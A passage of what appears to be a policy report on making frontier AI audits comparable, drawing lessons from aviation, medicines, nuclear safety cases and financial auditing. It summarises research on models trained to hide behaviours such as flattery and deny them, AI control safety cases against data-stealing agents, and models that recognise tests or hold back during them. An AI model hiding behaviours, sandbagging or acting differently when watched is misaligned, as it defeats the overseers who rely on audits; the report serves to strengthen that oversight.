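| The model always solves 8 in 100 and never solves the rest | 8% | 8% |

A developer could report 8% in all three cases, but the model would cross the threshold with ten attempts only in the first. An outsider can work this out only if someone publishes the results for each task. More attempts at the same tasks would make those results more precise, but wouldn't show how the model performs on tasks outside the test.

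The effect of extra attempts also varies a lot in practice. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute let six models resubmit answers up to 999 times. This multiplied scores by 1.11 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by 1.71 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The multiplier on Humanity's Last Exam was 1.39 when the models got no feedback and 2.03 when they learned whether each answer was right.

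Larger token budgets had equally uneven effects. Ten times the usual budget added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, while more than 600 times the usual budget added only 0.3 on a medical benchmark. Newer models also tended to gain more from large budgets, so a developer that always tests with a small one may underestimate how much its models have improved. No single correction factor can make scores from different budgets comparable.

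### What a clean report is worth

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if it would probably have found a fault if there were one. Suppose 20 out of 100 models have a serious fault, and auditors never raise a false alarm.

| | Audit that catches 30% of faults | Audit that catches 90% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models caught | 6 | 18 |
| Faulty models with a clean report | 14 | 2 |
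| Sound models with a clean report | 80 | 80 |
| Chance that a model with a clean report is faulty | 14 in 94, about 15% | 2 in 82, about 2% |

Both auditors can write "we found no serious faults", but after the weaker audit the chance of a fault has fallen only from 20% to 15%. A reader who doesn't know an audit's detection rate can't tell how much its result lowers the chance of a fault.

Researchers can plant faults in models to measure how often audits find them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With additional tools, the rate ranged from 22.3% to 58.0%, depending on the tool.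 Averaged across tools, the rate also varied with how the models had been trained, from 22.2% for the hardest group to 51.3% for the easiest.

If these were the detection rates in the illustration above, a model with a clean report would still have a 16% chance of a fault when audited with the worst tool and about a 10% chance with the best. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a skilled human team might do much better. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a sound one. They still show that "we audited the model for hidden behaviour" can describe checks of very different strength.

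Auditors also have to decide how much evidence justifies reporting a problem. *CleanScore* (2026), which presents a method for auditing benchmark results, simulated audits of 200 test items in which some scores had an artificial ten-point advantage. On a mathematics benchmark, one statistical rule detected the advantage in 96% of audits, while a stricter rule detected it in 5%. The stricter rule raised a false alarm in at most 0.4% of audits, but a reader who initially saw a 20% chance that a score was inflated would barely lower that estimate after a clean result under that rule.

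Checking a fixed number of claims also becomes less informative as documents get longer. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who checks five randomly chosen claims in a document that may contain two false ones. A document with two false claims passes 22% of the time if it has ten claims in total, and 88% of the time if it has 80. If a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the document is reliable, a pass raises that probability to 82% in the first case but only 53% in the second. To raise it to at least 80%, the reviewer must check five of the ten claims, or 40 of the 80.

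A reviewer with a fixed number of days can check only a small part of a system card as long as Anthropic's. A good auditor would focus on the most important claims rather than a random sample, which should help, but would still need to report how many claims they checked and how they chose them.

### Tracing a claim to its records

A claim is traceable if someone can follow it back to the model version, the questions, the raw answers, the scoring code and the decision that produced it. Without this trail, people can see that two results disagree but not why.

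Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how government institutes in Singapore, the UK and the US got different scores when they gave the same model, Llama-3.1 405B, the same test of school mathematics. Singapore's score was 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to different token limits and to differences in how their software extracted the final answers. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. An outsider with only the original three scores could have attributed the gap to chance.

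Auditing is much harder when each developer keeps records in its own way. An auditor might find a score in a spreadsheet but not the code that calculated it, or logs under an internal code name that nobody can match to a released model. The auditor then has to accept the developer's explanation or spend limited time reconstructing what happened.

Even when records exist, an auditor needs to know what they cover and who could have changed them. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) treats an AI agent's own account as the weakest evidence. Logs that a provider controls are better, but the provider could still alter them. If an outside party holds a digital fingerprint of each log, taken when the log was created, an auditor can detect later changes.

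A record can be authentic and still incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a survey of 3,413 public web addresses in which 74 readings stopped at exactly the software's size limit. A fingerprint of one of these readings would prove that nobody had tampered with it, but the reading would cover only the beginning of the page. Test logs have the same weakness if the software cuts off a model's answers. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose that every important record state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was excluded and why.

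### When an accurate audit misleads

An auditor can be right about everything they examine and still give readers the wrong idea of the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a developer's work as if it represented the whole. They describe four ways it can happen.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved model and overlooking riskier ones. A developer usually has many versions at once, including internal research models and custom versions for particular customers. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. Someone who read only the earlier evaluation would have accurate information about a less capable model with the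 same name.

Configuration drift occurs when the tested setup differs from the one in use, even if the weights are identical. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared answers to the same prompts from chat products and from the interfaces that programmers use (APIs), and found systematic differences. Accuracy was also lower with web search switched on. An auditor who tests a model only through its API may therefore be assessing a different product from the one most consumers use. An audit could also stop matching the product if the developer relaxes a filter the next day.

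A system can also be unsafe even when its parts are safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may behave differently when software gives it tools and a long task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* examined how models acting as agents handled tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The two models behaved safely in about 57% and 35% of cases, each in its best language. The highest rate in an earlier conversational exercise was about 99%. The two exercises used different models and topics, and the datasets were small, so the gap can't be attributed to the tools alone. But it is still a good reason not to assume that a safe chatbot will make a safe agent. Conversely, strong controls may keep a product safe even if the model inside it has dangerous abilities.

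The fourth error concerns security boundaries, because a developer may protect its public service well but leave its weights or research files exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen. An auditor who tested only customer logins and abuse monitoring at such a company could truthfully report good security, even though those protections would not stop someone from running stolen weights.

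No auditor can examine everything, so a standard wouldn't eliminate these errors. But it could make them easier to spot by requiring every audit report to list the developer's models, products and internal uses, mark which ones the auditor examined, and give the reasons for extending the conclusions to the rest. When each auditor and client negotiate their own scope and reporting format, readers may not learn that the unexamined models exist.

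### Careful developers and their buyers

Poor comparability also weakens developers' incentive to test thoroughly. Suppose one developer spends $20 million and six weeks on safety tests while a competitor spends $1 million and three days, and both announce that their models have undergone "extensive testing". Customers who can't tell the difference have no reason to pay more for the first model, so the careful developer bears the extra cost and loses six weeks of sales. Economists call this adverse selection, where sellers who provide higher quality are at a disadvantage because buyers can't observe it.

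Large customers can sometimes solve this by demanding evidence. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, note that carmakers usually have enough bargaining power to demand extensive certification from their suppliers. Small European companies that build on frontier models often can't negotiate the developer's terms, and they can't afford to repeat the tests themselves.

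The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about the market, and Brundage and colleagues don't measure the effect. Some developers already accept outside reviews that no law requires, presumably because they expect to benefit. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), which draws on interviews with 15 assurance practitioners and experts, also suggests that market forces could encourage wider use of assurance. But the market would reward careful developers only if customers could tell a demanding audit from a superficial one.

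Better information would solve only part of the problem. A company buying a coding assistant cares whether the assistant will damage its software. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger make a weapon, because most of that harm would fall on other people. Even well-informed buyers may therefore not pay enough to prevent it.

### One shared method or many?

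The problems above are arguments for common practice, but if all auditors test in the same way, they are likely to miss the same faults.

Ghanem and Al-Bander give a formula for the chance that two auditors both miss a fault. If each misses it with probability *p*, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, that chance is *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). If each misses 30% of faults, both miss 9% when their errors are independent and about 20% when the correlation is 0.5. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss 30%, so the second audit adds nothing. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of auditors provide no more evidence than two independent ones. The paper is mainly about AI auditors built on the same model as the system they audit, but the arithmetic also applies to people who share a method.

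*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al.) provides some evidence that different auditing methods find different faults. One tool, Petri, gave the investigator transcripts of the model in many prepared scenarios. The investigator's overall success rate was slightly lower with these transcripts (30.9%) than with ordinary chat alone (35.5%). But with the transcripts it identified a tendency to agree with users who were wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. For a hidden concern about animal welfare, the transcripts reduced its successes from 60 runs to 37. A standards body that required the method with the better average would have chosen ordinary chat, and its audits would usually have missed the tendency to agree with users who were wrong.

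Requiring both methods might not help either. When the investigator had the transcripts, it could still chat with the model, but it asked only about a third as many questions. A required tool can distract an auditor from a more productive line of inquiry.

Standard tests carry the risk that developers will tune models to pass them. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that standardisation is also one reason benchmarks measure frontier abilities poorly. It favours less standardised tests, but accepts that different groups' results may not be comparable and that variation between runs can exceed the differences between AI agents.

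These are good arguments for using several methods on the same model, but they are a much weaker defence of current practice, in which developers often use different methods on different models. If one company's tests would catch deception and another's would catch security flaws, neither company's model gets the benefit of both. Using several methods also has limits. Ghanem and Al-Bander recall an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. Later researchers explained that some inputs are harder than others, and well-hidden faults in AI models are probably also harder to find, whichever method is used.

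A common minimum that leaves auditors free to choose additional tests could preserve much of the benefit of diverse practices. Developers might have to report the success rate for single attempts and for a stated larger number of attempts, identify the version tested, keep the logs and list what the audit left out. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, takes a similar approach, setting out what to disclose about a test but not how to design it.

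The three-country pilot suggests that this can work. In a reading-comprehension test, the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for the model and got scores of 73.3%, 77.5% and 82.7%. Because they had recorded their choices, they could discuss how the instructions affected the results. They also learned more about the model from the spread than they would have from a single score. But these were public bodies running easy tests on an openly available model. A company that stood to gain commercially from reporting the lowest score might be less willing to disclose its choices.

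Auditors could also report how well their methods detect planted faults, which would make clean reports easier to interpret without requiring everyone to use the same tools. This would be only a rough guide, because in *AuditBench*, tools that worked well on models trained in one way often failed on models trained in another, and nobody knows which models' planted faults are most like real ones.

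A minimum is less helpful if auditors treat it as the whole job. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, cites research finding that audits could meet the requirements of New York City's law on automated hiring tools while assessing bias incompletely. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought that standards often limit the process and results of assurance. For example, an auditor who has ten working days and must spend eight on compulsory tests has only two left to follow up anything unexpected. This is a reason to keep the minimum short and mainly about reporting, especially since compulsory tests may soon be out of date.

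It also matters who chooses the test methods. Soder and Oueslati warn that wide discretion over methods creates opportunities to bias the results, and a developer with that discretion could choose the easiest test. Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor choose the methods and measures of success, and suggest registering the plan before anyone sees the results. Auditors could still change the plan if they found something unexpected, but they would have to explain why they dropped a planned test.

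## How do other safety-critical industries standardise development records?

Aviation, medicines and nuclear power each have industry-wide rules on what developers must record, but the rules were written to solve different problems. Aircraft makers needed an accepted way to show that software met its requirements. Drug regulators needed to know that laboratory data were genuine, and drug companies wanted to send the same file to several governments. Nuclear operators had to explain why a particular plant was safe. Frontier developers face versions of all these problems, but some of the solutions depend on things that a trained model doesn't have.

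### Aviation: more evidence where failure is worse

The rules for aircraft software grew out of routine certification work rather than a crash. Regulators originally treated software as an accessory to mechanical systems and judged its reliability by statistical testing. This approach works for parts that wear out, such as valves, but a software design error is present in every copy of a program and causes a failure whenever the triggering inputs occur. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, dates the move away from this approach to the late 1970s, when software had become complex enough for design errors to be a concern. RTCA, a US body that advises the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), issued the first guidelines, DO-178, in 1982.

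Finding the right level of detail for DO-178 took several attempts, according to *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA reconstruction of the reasoning behind the current version, DO-178C. The 1982 version was so general that developers complied by meeting its "intent". People took the more specific 1985 version too literally, and some refused to allow any way of organising development except the traditional one. The next version, finished in 1992, included more of the established practice so that projects would depend less on a few certification experts. A committee worked on DO-178C from March 2005 to November 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013.

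Before anyone applies DO-178C, a separate safety assessment determines how badly a software failure could affect the aircraft. This severity sets the software's level, which determines how many objectives the developer must meet. The developer must meet some of them "with independence", meaning that someone outside the development team must check them.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence |
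|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: could prevent continued safe flight and landing | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Moving from Level B to Level A, the top of aviation's scale, adds only two objectives but raises the number that need independence by 12. The highest level therefore mainly adds checking by a second person rather than more kinds of work.

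Most of the objectives concern a chain of records. Engineers turn the requirements for the whole system into high-level software requirements, then detailed ones, then source code, and finally the program that runs on the aircraft. Reviewers trace the chain downwards to look for requirements that nobody implemented, and upwards to look for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

Testers write each test from a requirement, not from the code. Someone who writes a test by reading the code tends to treat whatever the code does as the expected result, and can't discover a requirement that the programmer forgot (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, 2001). Once the tests pass, engineers measure how much of the code the tests exercised. Any unexercised code means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the code shouldn't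 be there.

At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself, a requirement called modified condition/decision coverage.

Suppose an alarm should sound if the landing gear is up (A) and the aircraft is either flying low (B) or has its flaps set for landing (C). In logical form, the rule is "A and (B or C)". Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

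| Test | A: gear up | B: flying low | C: flaps set | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Sounds |
| 2 | False | True | False | Silent |
| 3 | True | False | False | Silent |
| 4 | True | False | True | Sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the landing gear, and the alarm changes, so A affects the alarm. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. In general, a decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test cases* (2025) gives a procedure that always finds a set of *n* + 1 tests when each condition appears only once in the decision. This was true of 99.7% of the decisions in the large avionics systems the paper analysed.

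For a decision with 36 conditions, the rule requires 37 tests, whereas testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of roughly 20,000 logical expressions in software from five airborne systems, more than 80% had a single condition and only two had 36 or more.

The rule is a compromise and can miss errors. In the example, a programmer might accidentally make the alarm sound when the aircraft was low or had its flaps set for landing, but not both. The program would pass all four tests, yet the alarm would stay silent when both were true and the wheels were up. Even this partial check is expensive. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* cites an industry survey in which many developers called it difficult and its cost exorbitant.

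DO-178C is technically optional. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a developer that chooses to use it must follow all applicable parts and hand over any record on request. A developer that modifies approved software must first analyse what the change could affect, then repeat the relevant checks. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European counterpart, allows another method if it makes the software equally safe. American and European companies can therefore use the same records in both markets.

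The approach has a good record. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious aircraft incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are a later example of flawed requirements. Holloway and Graydon explain that complying with DO-178C shows that software is correct, but correct software is safe only if someone other than the developers has already worked out requirements that cover the dangers. They warn that the guidelines alone would work poorly in a software community where developers normally write their own requirements.

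### Medicines: genuine data and one dossier

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules on good laboratory practice for drug-testing laboratories in 1978 because its inspectors had found missing and invented data in animal studies in the mid-1970s. The most notorious case was at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a contractor that had tested many drugs and pesticides. In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own version of the rules, and its members agreed to accept safety studies that followed it. Companies then had less reason to repeat the same animal tests in every country.

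Good laboratory practice covers how staff conduct and record a study, but not whether it was the right study to do. Staff must have an approved written plan, and one named director is responsible for the whole study. They record raw data promptly, and sign and date it. Anyone who corrects an entry must leave the original readable and give a reason. A quality-assurance unit, separate from the people doing the study, inspects the work and signs a statement for the final report.

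The quality-assurance unit also keeps a master schedule of every study at the laboratory. An inspector can compare this schedule with the reports a company submitted and ask what happened to the unreported studies. A similar schedule of a frontier developer's tests would help with the completeness problem described earlier.

Good manufacturing practice arose from contaminated products. In 1941, sulfathiazole tablets contaminated with a sedative killed or injured nearly 300 people in the United States, and the FDA tightened its control of drug factories. Congress made good manufacturing practice a legal duty in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, and the FDA issued the first detailed rules the following year.

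Under US rules, a drug manufacturer keeps a record for each batch, showing who performed and who checked every significant step. It must investigate any unexplained discrepancy before releasing the batch. It also stores samples, so that if patients fall ill a year later, someone can test the batch they took. A pharmacist can return the affected batch and keep the rest of the stock.

Commercial interest, rather than a disaster, led to the shared format for drug applications. In the 1980s, a company with a new drug had to prepare separate applications for the United States, Europe and Japan, often rearranging the same studies under different headings. Regulators and industry associations from the three regions set up ICH in 1990 to align their technical requirements, and agreed on the Common Technical Document in November 2000. It became compulsory in Europe and Japan in July 2003, while the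 FDA strongly recommended it. Agreement took more than ten years from ICH's founding, and general use more than thirteen, even though companies stood to save money and regulators kept all their powers.

The document has five modules. The first holds local forms and labels, and differs by region. The other four are the same in all regions and contain summaries, manufacturing quality, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical studies. Reviewers in Tokyo and Washington can look for the same toxicology report in the same place, though they may still reach opposite decisions about the drug. Separate ICH guidelines cover which studies a company must do, such as how to test whether a drug stays stable in storage. ICH had finished many of these guidelines before the document itself.

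Medical-device software has its own standard, IEC 62304, first published in 2006. Like DO-178C, it is stricter where a failure could do more harm, but it has more detailed requirements for components developed elsewhere, known as "software of unknown provenance". The device maker must specify what it needs such a component to do and, for higher-risk software, review the supplier's published list of known faults. A company that builds a medical product on a frontier model is in a similar position because it can't see how the developer trained the model. A list of known failures for each version might help the company more than another benchmark score.

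### Nuclear records and the safety case

The US Atomic Energy Commission issued 18 quality-assurance criteria in 1970, during a boom in orders for large reactors. The criteria require someone other than the original designer to verify a design, and later changes must go through equally strict controls. An inspection record must identify the inspector, the result, whether it was acceptable, and what was done about any fault. Operators must also be able to retrieve the records. An engineer who discovers a bad weld, for example, can then find other welds made by the same person or with the same materials.

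These records can show that a company built a plant as designed, but they don't explain why the design is safe. British nuclear engineers began to write safety cases for this purpose after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The early ones were prose descriptions of the design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s, Britain considered adopting an American reactor with a computerised shutdown system. The engineers had no good way to fit computers into such a description, so they began to require an explicit argument connecting the evidence to each safety goal.

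Other industries turned to safety cases because rules based on past accidents didn't cover new kinds of accident. After 204 miners suffocated at Hartley Colliery in 1862, when a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft, Britain required at least two outlets for every seam. That rule was sensible for mines, but nobody could write a comparable rule in advance for a new kind of chemical plant. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens recommended that British regulators set goals instead, and that whoever creates a risk be responsible for controlling it.

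An explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, and an accident at Seveso in Italy later released a large quantity of dioxin. These accidents led to European rules requiring safety reports. Britain's offshore oil industry kept its older system until an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, after which Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases. Rushby reports that reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade. Safety cases may have contributed to the fall, but the inquiry also led to other reforms.

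The loss of a British military aircraft showed how badly a safety case can go wrong. On September 2, 2006, the Nimrod reconnaissance plane XV230 caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), a British government inquiry, found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

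Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers, and he concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as a "tickbox" exercise. As Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts it, the safety case became a "documentary rather than analytical exercise", while serious design flaws lay dormant for decades.

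A safety case that gives false assurance may be worse than no safety case. Having one on file gave people at the ministry a reason to assume that somebody had examined the fire risk, when they might otherwise have asked. The independent adviser didn't prevent this, so naming an outside adviser on a document doesn't guarantee that anyone outside has challenged it.

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be more proportionate and relevant, and proposed calling them "Risk Cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of setting out to prove safety. In a later speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that he had also recommended discouraging constant use of PowerPoint because it led audiences to watch rather than think. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has since used lessons from the Nimrod inquiry in its guide for inspectors, which covers the whole process of producing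 a safety case as well as the finished document.

### What carries over to AI

Practices that record what people did carry over well to frontier models, unlike those that depend on an exact description of what the product should do.

| Practice | Counterpart for a frontier model | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Master schedule of studies | A dated register of evaluations, including abandoned ones | Yes |
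| Batch records and stored samples | A record of each training run, with saved checkpoints | Yes |
| Common dossier | One order of contents for reports to several governments | Yes, but comparison also needs common test methods |
| Tracing | Links from a published claim to the test, model version and data | Partly |
| Analysis of changes | A decision about what to retest after an update | Partly |
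| Coverage of the code | None for the weights; the usual rules for the software around them | Only for the surrounding software |

A register of evaluations would be easier to keep than a laboratory's master schedule, because the software that runs a test could add the entry automatically. Deciding which tests to register would be harder, since a researcher who types five questions into a new model shouldn't have to file a study plan. A rule could cover any test that a developer cites in a release decision, together with every earlier run of the same test on that model or its checkpoints. This would make it much harder to hide an unfavourable result, although a developer could still run the test under another name.

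Tracing is useful for finding which models share a problem. If a developer discovers that test questions leaked into a dataset, it should be able to use its records of each training run to identify every model trained on that dataset. An auditor could use the same records to see which published scores to distrust. But this kind of tracing shows only where a model came from, not why it gives a particular answer.

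In aviation, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they can write code for each one. A frontier developer can write a requirement such as "refuse to help anyone make a nerve agent", but training adjusts an enormous number of weights together, and nobody writes a line of code that implements the refusal. Reviewers can test whether the model refuses particular requests, but they can't check a specific part of the model against the requirement.

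DO-178C also requires engineers to resolve any code that no requirement calls for, and this check is even harder to apply to frontier models. Developers value these models largely because training produces many abilities that nobody specified individually. A test suite based on requirements will find only the abilities that someone thought to write down, so it may miss a dangerous one.

Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by measuring how many neurons become active during testing, on the theory that a test suite that activates more of them is more thorough. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this theory in 2020 and found that suites with higher neuron coverage detected fewer defects. Activating a neuron reveals much less than running a line of code because there is no known requirement to check the neuron against.

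Ordinary software still surrounds every model, and developers can specify it exactly. Suppose an AI agent may delete a file only if the user has approved the task and the file is in either the project folder or a temporary folder. This rule has the same form, "A and (B or C)", so the same four tests apply. The configuration error that gave Claude models internet access during supposedly offline tests was in this surrounding software. Aviation's methods could therefore improve access controls, test environments and monitoring systems, even if they can't verify the model itself.

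Medicines are a closer comparison for the model itself. Nobody can predict all of a drug's effects from its chemical formula, so regulators rely on trials and on monitoring after approval. But a trial works because the patients in it resemble those who will take the drug later. People who want to misuse a model search for the rare request that gets past its safeguards and then share it, so they don't resemble a random sample of users. A developer could estimate accurately how the model behaves with ordinary users and still know little about what a determined attacker could do with it.

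Updates are also harder to check for AI than for aircraft. Software engineers can often show that a change to one part of a program doesn't affect another, but a narrow change to a model can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and the model then gave hostile answers to some questions unrelated to programming. After changing a model's weights, a developer would need strong evidence to justify retesting only the behaviour it meant to change.

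The FDA allows makers of AI-enabled medical devices to submit a plan that describes future changes, how they will test each one, and what results they will accept. They can then make those changes without a new application. A frontier developer could use a similar plan for routine updates and run a full set of tests for any other change. An auditor could then see in advance which changes the developer considered routine and challenge the list.

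A common dossier is probably the easiest element to copy. Its first section could contain the forms each government requires, and the rest could cover the model's construction, tests, safeguards and use in the same order everywhere. But the drug industry's experience suggests that the dossier would help most once developers agreed on how to run and report the main tests.

Finally, frontier developers mostly write their own requirements, which is the situation in which Holloway and Graydon think DO-178C alone would be inadequate. A developer could have perfect records showing that it met a threshold that was far too high. Aviation avoids this with a separate process that assesses the dangers and sets the level before anyone judges the software team's work against it. An AI equivalent would need someone outside the model's team to decide how bad a failure could be.

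### Safety cases for AI

Safety cases appeal to AI researchers because they don't require a detailed specification. A developer makes a claim about risk and can choose the evidence that best supports it, so the method may work better for new kinds of model than a fixed list of tests.

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues set out four main arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, or that it can be trusted not to try. For systems much more capable than people, the developer might eventually rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had already earned trust. The inability argument is the simplest, but it will no longer hold as models improve.

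Researchers have since worked out some of these arguments in detail. In 2024, Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for showing that a model can't give attackers dangerous help with hacking. It starts from the ways an attack could happen, identifies tasks that stand in for each one, and uses the model's performance on those tasks as evidence. The argument is sound only if it covers the important attacks, the tasks are no harder than the real attacks, and the testing draws out the model's full ability.

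In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI agent that might try to steal data from the company using it. A red team makes a model try to defeat the company's controls. The developer must then argue that the model attacked as capably as the real agent could, that the controls work at least as well in actual use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious. This approach can work even if the agent has bad intentions, but it fails if the agent can devise an attack that the red team couldn't produce.

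Doubt also accumulates in a long argument. Rushby calculates that if an overall claim depends on ten independent claims, each 99% likely to be true, it is about 90% likely to hold. If just one of the ten falls to 50%, the figure drops to 46%, and with a hundred claims at 99% each it is only 37%. Rushby considers such estimates crude and too pessimistic, but they show how much a single weak claim matters. In an AI safety case, the weak claim could easily be that the model did not hold back during testing, and good evidence for other claims would not make up for it.

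People who write a safety case also tend to look for evidence that supports it. Rushby recommends that reviewers search systematically for "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For a claim that a model behaves well, an obvious defeater is that the model recognised the test and behaved differently because of it. The developer would have to address that possibility or lower its confidence in the claim. A reviewer could also ask for a list of the defeaters considered, although the number of them is a poor measure of quality because an author can add many that are easy to answer.

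Rushby worries most about cases that a company designs from scratch and that hardly any outsiders review. He recommends basing their outline on templates that a whole field has examined closely. For frontier models, a shared template could require every developer to address known problems such as weak elicitation and test awareness, while leaving each free to choose its evidence. The template should also give the reason for each entry. The NASA reconstruction found that the committee behind DO-178C had broadly agreed on nearly all its objectives but seldom on the reasons for them. Without agreed reasons, it is hard to judge whether a new method is an adequate substitute, and AI developers will often want to substitute new methods.

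A template wouldn't prevent another accident like the Nimrod crash if developers filled it in only to satisfy a rule. Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that AI audits could become a checkbox exercise. They also propose that findings lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. A safety case that followed this proposal would state in advance the conditions it depends on, such as a limit on which tools an agent can use. If staff gave the agent a new tool, they would have to revise the case before relying on it again.

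## How have other fields kept auditors competent and independent?

Careful records help only if the auditor can understand them and feels free to report problems. In most fields the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that they knew of no audit market that worked differently. They cited a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the agency that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

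Finance, aviation, nuclear power and brokerage have all faced conflicts like this one, and have mostly managed them by adding oversight rather than removing them.

### Financial auditing: common rules and fixed wording

Financial auditors work from criteria that other people have already written, which gives them an advantage over auditors of frontier developers. American companies follow the accounting rules of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, and companies in most other large economies follow international ones. These rules set, for example, when a company may count a sale as revenue. Separate auditing standards cover how auditors plan their work, what evidence they need and how they report. An auditor who disagrees with a client about a figure can therefore cite a rule that neither of them wrote.

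Auditors also offer two standard levels of assurance. In a full audit, they aim for reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. They test the company's controls, inspect stock and ask banks to confirm balances, then state that the accounts are fair in all material respects. In a review, they give only limited assurance. They mostly question managers and check whether the figures look plausible, then state that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a material error. This wording hardly varies between firms, so an experienced investor can tell which kind of work the auditor did. Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports have no such standard wording.

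### Enron and the creation of the PCAOB

Arthur Andersen audited the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Enron had used outside partnerships to keep debts off its balance sheet. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting the client. Andersen staff later shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had collapsed.

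American audit firms largely policed themselves by reviewing each other's work until July 2002, when Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). PCAOB (2026) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation that oversees the audits of public companies. It writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. Public companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, which Canadian Accountant puts at $306 million after a recent cut of 18.4%.

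The Act also requires a committee of independent directors, rather than the executives who prepare the accounts, to hire the auditor. It bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge must hand the audit to another partner after five years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms periodically. Congress didn't require this, and companies still choose and pay their auditors.

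### What the inspections find now

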